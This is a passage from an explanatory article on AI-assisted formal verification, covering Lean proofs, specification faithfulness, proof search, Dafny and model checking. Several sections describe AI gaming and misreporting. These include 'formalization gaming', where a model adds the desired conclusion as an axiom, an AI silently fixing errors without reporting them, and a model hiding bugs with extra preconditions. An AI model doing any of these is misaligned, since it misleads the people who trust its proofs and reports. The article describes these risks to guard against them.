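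The Lean version uses one more derivative of $F$, so it is a weaker result. In a second step, which bounds the effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code doesn't guarantee the written proof is correct. They accept that the code establishes the theorem and don't claim to have found an error in the written proof.

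The answer to the mathematical question therefore doesn't depend on this mismatch. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean code, the final theorem is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. Lean has checked that the formal argument leads to this theorem, whichever bounds it uses on the way. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to compare its formal statement with the intended question, and can ignore the pressure estimate.

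The mismatch matters to people who want to use the written proof. A mathematician who cites the $m+4$ bound in another paper cannot rely on a Lean theorem about $m+5$. A student learning the method needs the written argument to be right. Similarly, if a model supplies a program, a formal proof and an English explanation of why the program works, the checker has not checked the explanation.

Formalising a text can still expose mistakes in it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, Axiom reported finding 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. But an AI can repair an error without mentioning it, as ChatGPT-6 could have done with the polynomial. A project meant to check the written text should require a report of every step the AI changed.

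### Why no translator can handle every text

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating a text faithfully can be extremely hard. Suppose a textbook gives a list of polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \ldots$ with integer coefficients. For one of them, $p_e$, it defines $n_e$ as the smallest whole number $n\ge 0$ such that no choice of natural numbers for the other variables, $x_1$ to $x_k$, makes the polynomial equal to zero. It then defines $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and states that $(r_e+1)^2=r_e^2+2r_e+1$.

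The algebra is trivial, but $r_e$ only exists if $n_e$ does, which means that

$$\exists n\;\forall x_1,\ldots,x_k\quad p_e(n,x_1,\ldots,x_k)\ne 0.$$

By the theorem, when $k$ is at least 9, no program can decide for every $e$ whether this holds, even one that can look up whether any given program eventually stops. The proof uses a known result that polynomial equations can simulate computer programs. For each program, the list contains a polynomial for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input $n$. So $n_e$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input, and deciding that is harder than deciding whether a program stops on one given input. Adding more alternating layers of "there is" and "for all" can make the problem arbitrarily hard within the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems.

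Lean can accept a translation that changes the meaning of the original sentence. For example, if $p_e = x_1+x_2-n$, the equation $x_1+x_2=n$ always has the solution $x_1=n$, $x_2=0$, so $n_e$ doesn't exist. But Lean's usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives $n_e=0$ and $r_e=1$, and Lean accepts the identity even though the original sentence is about a number that doesn't exist.

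The theorem applies only to a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text, so it doesn't cover one that sometimes answers "I can't tell". Human translators face the same limit. A practical way around the example is to state the existence of $n_e$ as an explicit assumption. This would show readers exactly what remains unproved, which is what someone checking a specification needs, though Bastounis and colleagues could object that it changes the text, since the textbook took existence for granted. Like Proposer Independence, the theorem doesn't establish how often errors occur in ordinary cases.

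The record so far is mixed. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had formalised much of 26 mathematics textbooks. Hales lists this among the year's milestones, but Lean users soon found serious problems. One user, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, examined a book for which Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements and couldn't find a single accurate one. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Quanta Magazine reports that experts were satisfied with later work by Anthropic and Axiom, so the technology may have improved a lot in a few months, although the experts' satisfaction doesn't amount to a line-by-line check of the definitions.

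### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

*From 67% to 97%* (2026), a GitHub note by the user igorrivin, describes a test of Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. Even if every failed proof was for a mismatched statement, at least about 30% of the problems ended with an accepted proof of the wrong theorem, which a better proof checker would not have prevented.

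In software, a common mistake is to derive the specification from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. Language models received the contest problem and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A verifier then checked the program against that specification. A good specification should make an incorrect program fail, but some incorrect programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the bug or because the model had copied the bug into the specification as intended behaviour.

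More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem. The formal pipeline was also worse at identifying incorrect programs than an existing method in which a language model reasons informally about the code. A proof against an unreliable specification can therefore be worse evidence than an informal judgement about the actual requirement, so a builder should write the specification before looking at any candidate.

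If a pass counts as success, the proposer has an even stronger incentive to get the specification wrong. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) use the term *formalization gaming* for a model exploiting the gap between a valid proof and a faithful translation. They note that this gap is especially wide in logic puzzles, where the model writes its own axioms. The model could, for example, add the desired conclusion as an axiom and prove it in one line.

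Locking the formal statements before proving starts keeps the prover from weakening any that are too hard to prove. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud et al., 2026) describes a workflow that first drafts the statements with their proofs left blank. A language model compares each draft with the source document and either approves it or sends it back. The workflow then locks the approved statements, and the prover can only fill in the proofs. The workflow still depends on the language model's review to catch errors in the statements.

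### Asking people what they meant

The wording of a request does not always settle what the specification should be. "Remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4" could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both are sensible and easy to formalise. Lahiri uses this example to argue that only the user can say whether a specification is right. He uses the term *intent formalisation* for the general task of turning what a person wants into statements that a program can check. The statements can range from a few example outputs to a complete specification.

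The user's time is limited, so it makes sense to ask about cases where plausible interpretations disagree. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is correct. One answer can eliminate many candidates. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs when they used TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so the gain could be quite different in a large system, where two interpretations may differ only after a long sequence of events.

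Users can also check a formal specification by having a model translate it back into English. The model must not see the original requirement, or it may repeat the requirement instead of describing the specification. In Amster and colleagues' tool, one model writes this blind translation and a second model compares it with the requirement. In one test, the requirement was to remove the *first* item of a list. The translation described a result containing everything except the *last* item, which exposed a wrong index in the specification.

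Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. They scored it by averaging the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of wrong ones it caught. It scored 88% to 93%, depending on the language. A single model that read both texts at once and used the same list of things to look for scored 83% to 89%.

The average doesn't show a trade-off that matters for safety. On Lean, the two-step tool accepted about 87% of the faithful statements, compared with about 71% for the single model, but it caught only 88% of the wrong ones, compared with 96%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid proving the wrong theorem might prefer the single model despite its extra false alarms. The two-step tool's advantage also nearly disappeared in a variant where the strongest judge could read the formal statement as well. Many of the wrong statements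 came from simple edits, such as negating a theorem or changing a number, so the tool may do worse on the subtler mistakes that people and models make in practice.

A blind translation therefore helps the person who reads the definitions, but doesn't replace that person. It works best on one definition at a time, because a summary of 5,600 lines would omit most of the details that could be wrong.

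### Whose preferences the specification expresses

So far, the specification has only had to capture one intent, such as what a programmer means by "sorted" in a private script. But suppose the loop produces a controller that decides which homes lose power during an electricity shortage. People could specify that it must cut off as few customers as possible, share outages equally between districts, or protect a district with many medical patients. A checker can verify any of these, but the people affected may disagree about which one to use, and testing can't show that either side is mistaken.

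*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK funding agency ARIA, treats this as an open research problem. As AI takes over the search for proofs, more of what people have to trust is in the specifications, which include choices about acceptable risk. The plan calls for ways to let affected groups deliberate about those choices, and for mathematical bargaining methods to combine their preferences. It aims for specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection.

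A bargaining method can make the disagreement precise, but it can't remove it. Suppose two districts rate how much better each rule would be for them than the current one:

| Rule | Gain for district A | Gain for district B | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the fewest customers | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Give some priority to medical patients | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
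| Share outages equally | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Choosing the largest total selects the first rule, choosing the largest product selects the second, and choosing the rule that does most for the district that gains less selects the third. The product method, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, has the advantage that district A can't change the result by multiplying all its ratings by ten. But it measures gains relative to the current rule, so a district that already does well under that rule starts from a stronger position. Someone has to choose the method as well as the rule, and both districts have a reason to misreport their ratings.

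Mathematics can't settle who has the right to make that choice. If a regulator or an elected body already has the authority, the builder should ask it to approve the rule, because technical skill doesn't give the builder the right to decide how a city shares its outages. If nobody clearly has the authority, the people who bear the risk have a strong claim to be consulted, even if they can't read the formal version. They can still judge concrete cases, such as which homes would lose power on a particular winter evening under each rule.

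It helps to keep the disputed clauses separate from the technical ones. "The controller never overloads a line" and "district A gets no more outages than district B" can be separate statements, with a record of who approved each and why. If the public later rejects the second, engineers can replace it and run the loop again without reopening the first, as long as the proof of the first doesn't depend on the second.

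## Running the loop with a proof assistant

Once people have settled the specification, the proposer writes a formal proof, and the proof assistant either accepts it or returns an error. The builder has to choose how the proposer searches for the proof, which affects how much compute the search takes and which theorems the proposer can prove.

### One theorem, from goal to acceptance

The compare-and-swap step from the sorting routine puts the smaller of two numbers first and the larger second. Suppose a programmer wants to prove in Lean that this step doesn't change their sum. For natural numbers $a$ and $b$, the goal is

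$$\min(a,b)+\max(a,b)=a+b.$$

1. The proposer splits the proof into two cases, $a\le b$ and $b\le a$. Lean accepts this step and replaces the goal with two goals, one for each case.
2. In the first case, the proposer uses two library lemmas to replace $\min(a,b)$ with $a$ and $\max(a,b)$ with $b$. The goal becomes $a+b=a+b$, which Lean closes automatically.
3. In the second case, the proposer tries the same line again and Lean returns an error. Given $b\le a$, the first lemma is about $\min(b,a)$, and the goal doesn't contain that expression.
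4. The proposer switches to the mirror-image lemmas, which replace $\min(a,b)$ with $b$ and $\max(a,b)$ with $a$. Lean accepts them but reports that $b+a=a+b$ is still unproved.
5. The proposer adds the lemma that the order of addition doesn't matter. No goals remain, and the kernel checks the finished proof:

```
theorem swap_keeps_sum (a b : ℕ) : min a b + max a b = a + b := by
  rcases le_total a b with h | h
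  · rw [min_eq_left h, max_eq_right h]
  · rw [min_eq_right h, max_eq_left h, add_comm]
```

The proposer can also write `sorry` in place of a proof it doesn't have yet. Lean then compiles the file with a warning, so the proposer can work on other parts first. The loop has to reject any final proof that still contains a `sorry`.

Some errors can be fixed without calling the model again. *IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a tool that connects a language model to Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant. If the model cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the tool deletes the citation before checking again. If a proof fails, the tool first tries Sledgehammer, Isabelle's built-in search for a proof from known lemmas, and calls the model again only if Sledgehammer also fails.

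### Writing and repairing a whole proof

The simplest method is to ask the model for a complete proof, return Lean's errors, and ask again. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, tested this on 423 tasks that each required a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. In the basic version, the model had five attempts, saw only its latest attempt and the errors, and had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-5.4, then a mid-tier OpenAI model, solved 24.6% of the tasks.

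Yao then let the model reason, keep the whole conversation and search Lean's library. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten model calls and 95.0% within 50. Yao made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped most. The ten-call run cost about $65 at list prices, compared with $24 for the basic version, but the cost per solved task rose only from about 23 cents to 26.

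The hardest tasks were 62 programs for arithmetic on very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Calls 21 to 30 solved more tasks than the first 20 calls had, whereas independent tries would have solved fewer new tasks in each block of ten. Yao suggests that the model may have stuck with a poor first strategy for many calls before switching to a better one. A builder who stopped at 20 calls would have badly underestimated the model. Extra calls helped the smaller GPT-5.4-mini much less. It solved 8 of the 62 tasks within ten calls and 11 within 50.

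### Searching step by step

Tree search keeps several unfinished proofs and extends the most promising one, so a bad first step doesn't spoil the whole attempt. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, used it on theorems from seL4, an operating-system kernel that people had already proved correct in Isabelle. The original project took about 20 person-years and produced over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C code. The search repeats four steps:

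1. Take the unfinished proof with the highest score and ask a small language model for possible next steps.
2. Run each step in Isabelle. If one fails, try to repair it by substituting a common proof command or a similar lemma.
3. Discard duplicates and any unfinished proof with a goal that a quick search shows to be false.
4. Score the remaining unfinished proofs and start again.

The score is based on the probabilities that the model assigned to the steps so far. Suppose the model gave one possible first step a probability of 60% and another 30%. If the best continuation of the 60% step has a probability of 20%, that line of proof scores $0.6\times0.2=12\%$, so the search turns to the other first step, which still scores 30%.

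The third step is useful because a valid move can lead to a goal that is impossible to prove. In the example above, the proposer could try to match the two sums term by term and prove that $\min(a,b)=a$ and $\max(a,b)=b$. These would imply the theorem, so Lean allows the move, but both are false when $a=1$ and $b=0$. A quick test with small numbers finds this counterexample before the search spends more time on the proof. If the search runs out of iterations, Sledgehammer tries to prove the remaining goals.

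A system built by He and colleagues proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 kernel. An earlier system, which also used small models trained on seL4 proofs, proved 88 of 1,077 (8.2%). Working with the new system reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. People had already designed the kernel, stated the theorems and built the lemma libraries, so the results don't show that the system could verify a new kernel by itself.

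Yao also tried tree search with GPT-5.4. A parent agent chose which line of work to continue and sent sub-agents to extend it, with the same limit of 50 calls per task. The table compares tree search with the single continuous conversation.

| Method | GPT-5.4, 10 calls | GPT-5.4, 50 calls | Tokens per task for GPT-5.4, 50 calls | GPT-5.4-mini, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous conversation | 60.3% | 95.0% | 52,000 | 57.0% |
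| Search over unfinished proofs | 43.7% | 67.8% | 75,000 | 49.6% |
| Search over whole conversations, final version | 56.5% | 88.2% | 55,000 | 54.8% |

In the first search design, a new sub-agent received the unfinished proof but not the library searches and failed attempts behind it. The sub-agents therefore repeated much of that work, making about 11 library searches per submitted proof, compared with about five in the continuous conversation. Giving them the earlier conversation raised the success rate to 88.2%. On the large-number tasks, this version was ahead until it had used about 120,000 tokens per task, then fell behind. Yao's explanation is that switching helps the model find a workable strategy but interrupts the long series of repairs that a hard proof needs.

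The two studies used different tasks, proof assistants and models, so 77.6% and 95.0% aren't comparable. He and colleagues chose small models, with about 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and found that these predicted one step more reliably than several. A builder with a strong general model should probably start with one continuous conversation and add tree search only if tests show that the model gets stuck on bad strategies.

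### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

The proof of a large theorem may be too long for one conversation, so the proposer can write an outline that proves the theorem from several unproved lemmas, then work on each lemma separately. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes a system that combines outlines with step-by-step search and runs on an ordinary computer. The system proved some lemmas that Sledgehammer couldn't. Language models wrote all of its code, but they struggled to implement the part that fills and repairs gaps in an outline.

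Outlines also let many agents work at once. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where anyone's agents can contribute to a shared proof. One example is the theorem behind the Sensitivity Conjecture, a former open problem in computer science. The theorem is that if you choose more than half the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, at least one of them has $\sqrt{n}$ or more chosen neighbours. In the outline, this follows from four lemmas about matrices, which four agents can prove independently.

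Chen and colleagues give two reasons why such a team doesn't scale if all the agents work in the same files, replacing each `sorry` with a proof. The agents interfere with each other's edits, and changing one proof can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. Earlier projects, which used tens of thousands of agents and had five-figure budgets, avoided conflicts by merging changes one at a time, but the queue became a bottleneck.

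Prove2Me stores each lemma's statement separately from its proof. An agent can use a lemma before anyone has proved it, and a new proof doesn't affect the files that use the lemma. People check only the main theorem, the definitions it depends on and a few milestone lemmas. Agents can add other lemmas without human review, because the main theorem still needs a complete proof. A false lemma can waste a lot of work, so the platform also accepts proofs that a lemma is false.

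### What OpenAI's 4,000 problems produced

OpenAI's October 2026 catalogue shows what such a loop can produce across many areas of mathematics. Published counts of its contents differ, partly because they measure different things. The table combines the figures Buzzard gives on Xena with those Kang and Kim took from press reports and the README file in OpenAI's repository.

| Number | What it counts |
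|---|---|
| about 4,000 | problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | manuscripts at release on 6 October |
| 719 | manuscripts according to the README on 9 October |
| 372 | families into which the 722 manuscripts fall |
| about 325 | manuscripts with some Lean code (45% of 722) |
| 290 | theorems with Lean code |
| about 252 | theorems with Lean code that states the paper's main result |

Buzzard reports that OpenAI retracted three papers because of a sign error, which would explain the drop from 722 to 719. The yield was about 18% if each manuscript counts as a solved problem, or about 9% if each family does. Theorems with Lean code for the paper's main result amount to about 6% of the problems. OpenAI lists the review status of its Lean catalogue as unchecked, so even these theorems can't be counted as confirmed. According to the README, some results without Lean code could also have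 problems.

None of the three retracted papers had Lean code, which is weak evidence that formal checking catches errors. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six ($0.55^3\approx0.17$). The evidence is even weaker if the same sign error affected all three.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that OpenAI reported an average of three hours of model work per result. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but he calls believing them on that basis basically an appeal to authority, because mathematicians normally convince themselves by questioning an argument until they understand it.

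### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how far splitting a problem into lemmas can go. Dozens of Claude agents worked on Prove2Me from 7 to 17 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the final proof uses 29,511 theorems and runs to 13 million lines, about 2.5 million of which are automatically generated boilerplate. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in all. They produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem in the final proof.

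People wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other Lean code and no mathematics. They also set priorities, with instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Anthropic explains that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. In response, the team made its most important intervention, moving the work to Prove2Me, where the agents could see what was still unproved in a shared graph of theorems.

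The agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case worked. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. These small calculations take little effort compared with a failed proof search, so they belong in the loop even when the final checker is completely reliable.

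Prove2Me marked the theorem "Proved" before the check was finished. The platform compiles each proof separately and assumes that the lemmas used in the proof are true. If lemma A used lemma B and lemma B used lemma A, both proofs could compile even if both lemmas were false, so the team had to check that no chain of lemmas led back to itself. The morning after the run, they recompiled every proof outside the platform, and the next day they built the whole proof as a single Lean project. The build confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and contained no `sorry`. An alternative Lean kernel also accepted the proof.

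Smaller projects need much less computing power. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three consumer subscriptions for three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Proving published algorithms correct in Dafny

In Dafny, the programmer supplies the program, its specification and hints such as invariants, and an automatic solver called Z3 looks for the rest of the proof. Unlike in Lean, no small kernel rechecks the result, so users have to trust both Dafny and Z3.

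In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly about networks. The agent first turned each published description into pseudocode and a formal specification. A person reviewed both, and a tool then locked the specification and every definition it depended on. The agent wrote the program in both Python and Dafny, tested the Python version on random inputs, and started on the proof.

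Before trying to prove an invariant, the agent tested it. Suppose a program starts with $x=0$ and adds 2 on every pass through a loop, and the proposed invariant is "$x$ is never 7". This is true in every real run, but the proof must show that one pass preserves the invariant from *any* state that satisfies it. The state $x=5$ satisfies it, and one pass from there gives 7. The testing tool finds such cases by slightly changing states from real runs. A better invariant is "$x$ is even", which every pass preserves and which rules out 7.

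The finished files contain about 74,500 lines, and Dafny checks them in about 20 minutes on six processor cores. They include the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a network stays connected after losing any two nodes. Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this test. For 19 of the 37 algorithms, the first successful check came about a day after the agent recorded the pseudocode. The slowest took 123 days, including long periods when work stalled.

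The amount of human help varied. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up as many nodes in a network as possible, a person only chose the problem and monitored progress, but the agent could draw on a detailed Isabelle proof that others had published. Several other algorithms stalled for weeks until the researchers added tools that measured where the solver was spending its effort. An algorithm that splits a network into triconnected parts was still unfinished after 16,658 lines. The agent had been repeating itself without making progress until a discussion with a person led to the idea of graphing the dependencies between lemmas.

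These algorithms are all well known, so the model's training data probably included descriptions of them. Wesselink and colleagues also didn't compare their workflow with experts working without AI. Their results show that this kind of work is now practical for published algorithms, but not how well the workflow would perform on a company's undocumented code.

### Why proofs stall or stop working

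*Missing libraries.* A formal proof can use a known theorem only if someone has formalised it, so the Fermat agents first had to formalise large parts of modern number theory. They proved many of the famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, so the next project may not be able to reuse them. Specialised software libraries cause a similar problem, because a model may have little information about them. When He and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models from late 2025, to prove a theorem from seL4 that takes an expert three steps, both misused a specialised proof command and cited lemmas that didn't exist. A library search tool can help if the library contains what the proof needs.

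*Timeouts.* A timeout is hard to interpret because the claim may be false, the proof may lack a fact, or the solver may have too many facts to consider at once. Wesselink and colleagues had the third problem with the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the nodes that every route from a starting point must pass through. Its main routine had 36 timeouts. The agent hid most definitions from the solver and revealed them only inside the short lemmas that needed them. This removed all the timeouts and reduced the solver's work by about 93%.

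Checking each claim separately often helps too, but it made another proof run out of memory. It's usually best to look for a counterexample before trying to make a proof faster. In seven cases where every speed-up had failed, Wesselink and colleagues found that the claims were false.

The quickest fix for a proof that times out is to raise the time limit, but then everyone who checks the proof later has to wait longer too. About 11,700 of the 60,474 files in the Fermat proof set their own computing limits. Some allow up to 2,000 times Lean's default, and others have no limit.

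Updating a proof assistant or its library can break existing proofs, because they rely on the names of library lemmas and the exact behaviour of automatic proof commands. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the 29,511 proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. Prove2Me avoids this by tying each project to a particular version of Lean and its library, but a project then can't use results from another version. A team that expects to maintain verified software for years should plan to run the loop again after updates.

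A clean build of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard's own computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a large enough machine. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because compiling unknown Lean code can run commands that delete files.

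Some of that size is avoidable. According to an assessment Claude wrote for Anthropic, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Proving each lemma in isolation let the agents work in parallel, but it led them to repeat one another's work. Without the copies, the proof would take less compute to recheck, and the kernel would catch any mistake made in removing them.

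## Running the loop with a model checker

A model checker explores a design's possible behaviours automatically, so the proposer only has to propose a design and doesn't have to find a proof, as it would with a proof assistant. The checker returns either a pass or a *trace*, a list of steps that ends in a violation. Model checking is especially useful when several things happen at once, as with the two copies of the sorting routine that shared memory.

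### Exploring every state of a lock

Suppose two processes, A and B, share a printer, and a lock is meant to stop them from printing at the same time. The proposer suggests that each process repeat three steps:

1. Wait until the lock is free.
2. Take the lock and start printing.
3. Release the lock and go back to waiting.

A *state* describes the whole system at one moment, which here means what each process is doing and whether the lock is free. A *transition* is one step by one process. Each process can be waiting, about to take the lock, or printing, so there are $3\times3\times2=18$ conceivable states. The checker starts with both processes waiting and the lock free. It works out every possible next state, then every state that can follow those, and so on. In the ninth state it reaches, both processes are printing. Because it tries shorter runs first, the trace it returns is as short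 as possible:

| Step | Event | A | B | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | waiting | waiting | free |
| 1 | A finds the lock free | about to take it | waiting | free |
| 2 | B finds the lock free | about to take it | about to take it | free |
| 3 | A takes the lock | printing | about to take it | taken |
| 4 | B takes the lock | printing | printing | taken |

B checked the lock before A took it and didn't check again. The fix is to check and take the lock in a single step that nothing can interrupt, which most processors support. The system can then reach only three states: both waiting, only A printing, and only B printing. Every transition from these states leads to one of the three, so the processes never print at the same time.

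"Never both at once" is a *temporal property*, a requirement on how a system behaves over time. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic, where $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment". Two natural requirements for the lock are

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\text{print}_A\wedge\text{print}_B)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathsf{G}\,(\text{wait}_B\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\text{print}_B).$$

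The first is a *safety* property, which rules out something bad. A finite trace is enough to show a violation. The second is a *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens, here that every request by B is served. No finite trace can violate it, because B might still get the printer later. But a system with finitely many states must eventually repeat a state, so the checker can look for a loop in which B waits forever.

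The repaired lock has such a loop, in which A takes the lock, B tries and fails to take it, A releases it, and the steps repeat. A second repair makes a process that has finished printing hand the lock directly to the other process if that process is waiting. B then waits for at most one of A's jobs, assuming that every print job ends and that both processes keep getting turns. The model has to include these assumptions, or the checker will report a run in which A prints forever.

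### Counterexample-guided synthesis

These repairs followed an algorithm called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. It looks for a design $w$ that works in every case $x$, so the goal has the form $\exists w\,\forall x\,R(w,x)$:

1. Start with an empty list $C$ of counterexamples.
2. Propose a design $w$ for which $R(w,x)$ holds for every $x$ in $C$.
3. Search for a case $x$ in which $R(w,x)$ fails.
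4. If there is no such case, return $w$. Otherwise, add $x$ to $C$ and go back to step 2.

For the lock, $x$ is the order in which the processes take turns. The first counterexample is the order A, B, A, B, and the second is A, B, A repeated forever. The final design works for both and for every other order.

The algorithm must finish if there are finitely many possible designs, because each counterexample rules out at least the current one, but it may run forever if there are infinitely many. We can't use the $4/\delta$ formula to predict how long it will take, because each counterexample changes the chance that the next proposal succeeds.

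In older systems, a solver performs step 2 and guarantees that each new design handles every case in $C$. A language model may repeat an old mistake, so a builder should run each proposal on the saved counterexamples before starting a full search.

*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes Python functions that guide a planning program. A checker looks for violations in a fixed set of training tasks, stops at the first one it finds, and returns it to the model. Because it checks only those tasks, a function that passes may still fail on a new one. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved a model's results in experiments on learning text patterns, especially when the counterexamples came in clusters.

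### When the AI also writes the formal model

Writing a formal model and its properties takes expertise, so it is appealing to have the proposer write them too. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. A language model writes or edits the formal model and the queries, UPPAAL checks them, and the language model explains the results to the user. Each of the paper's seven case studies is a single session with Claude.

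In one session, Claude explored Fischer's protocol, a lock that relies on timing. To enter the critical section, a process writes its number in a shared variable within two time units. It then waits until more than two units have passed, and enters if the variable still contains its number. When Claude changed "more than two" to "two or more", UPPAAL found a six-step violation in 0.007 seconds. With that change, one process can check the variable at exactly the last moment when another may still write to it, which a random simulation would rarely reproduce.

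Claude also predicted that removing a different time limit would let two processes in at once. UPPAAL showed that this still couldn't happen, but that the system could now get stuck. When the user asked whether every request is eventually served, UPPAAL's first counterexample was a process that stayed idle forever. UPPAAL found a real starvation loop, which took 15 steps, only after Claude changed the model so that processes couldn't idle.

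In another session, a machine had to push black boxes off a conveyor belt. A sensor started a timer for each black box, and a piston pushed when the timer reached 75. But boxes could arrive at intervals of 10, so a second black box could reset the timer and let the first one go past the piston. Claude gave each black box its own timer, and the properties passed. It then went back to a single timer to confirm that they would fail. This check is useful when the same AI writes the model and the queries, because a query might be so weak that it passes even when the model is faulty.

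The sessions saved the researchers a lot of work. The conveyor belt session took 17 minutes, and another fixed two bugs in a traffic model that they had repeatedly failed to repair. But Dolog and colleagues describe these results as their own judgements, not measurements. The case studies show that the approach can work, but not how often an AI-written model misrepresents the system.

### Checking unsafe Rust code

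Some model checkers work directly on program code, so nobody has to write a separate model. Kani does this for Rust, a programming language whose compiler normally prevents memory errors such as reading past the end of a list. Programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to bypass some of the compiler's checks, but then they have to avoid the errors themselves. Kani still needs a specification for each function, consisting of a *precondition* (what the caller must provide) and a *postcondition* (what the function must deliver).

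In *KAPILOT*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026) use language models to write these specifications. Their system, KaPilot, first extracts a list of safety requirements from the function's documentation. It doesn't show the function's code to the model that writes the specification, because the model might copy a bug from the code into the specification. Another model reviews the draft, and then Kani checks the function against it. If the check fails, the errors and counterexamples go back to the model that wrote the specification.

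KaPilot also tests whether a pass is *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because no input meets the preconditions. It adds the postcondition "false", which no run can satisfy. If Kani still reports a pass, no run reached that postcondition, so the original pass was vacuous.

The researchers tested KaPilot on 54 functions from Rust's standard library for which experts had already written specifications. Two reviewers counted a passing specification as good if its precondition was no stricter than the experts' and its postcondition was no weaker. The table compares KaPilot's results with GPT-5 to those of AutoSpec, an earlier method that derives specifications from the code.

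| Method | Passed Kani | Good |
|---|---|---|
| KaPilot | 48 | 31 |
| KaPilot without review of the safety requirements | 25 | 6 |
| KaPilot without review of the draft specification | 36 | 12 |
| Simple prompting with Kani's feedback | 28 | 8 |
| AutoSpec, adapted for Kani | 40 | 17 |

Even with the full system, about 35% of the specifications that passed were not good. For example, one function returns a pointer to a requested memory address. The AI-written postcondition required only that the pointer not be null, while the experts' version also required it to point to the requested address. On 70 functions from popular Rust libraries, 50 specifications passed, but it is unknown how many were good because there were no expert versions to compare them with.

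This loop carries a risk that the lock example didn't have. A counterexample changed the lock's design, but in KaPilot it changes the specification, so the model can hide a real bug by adding a precondition that excludes the inputs that trigger it. Seven of the 48 passing specifications had stricter preconditions than the experts had written. A person should therefore review any precondition that the loop adds after a failure.

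### Finding invariants for computer chips

Chip makers have a strong reason to use model checkers, because they can't easily repair a chip after manufacturing it. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial et al., 2026) reports that verification takes an estimated 60–70% of the cost and time of developing a chip. In the research it reviews, language models mostly propose things that a conventional tool can check. One of the most useful is an invariant, like the one that proved the cart stays on its track.

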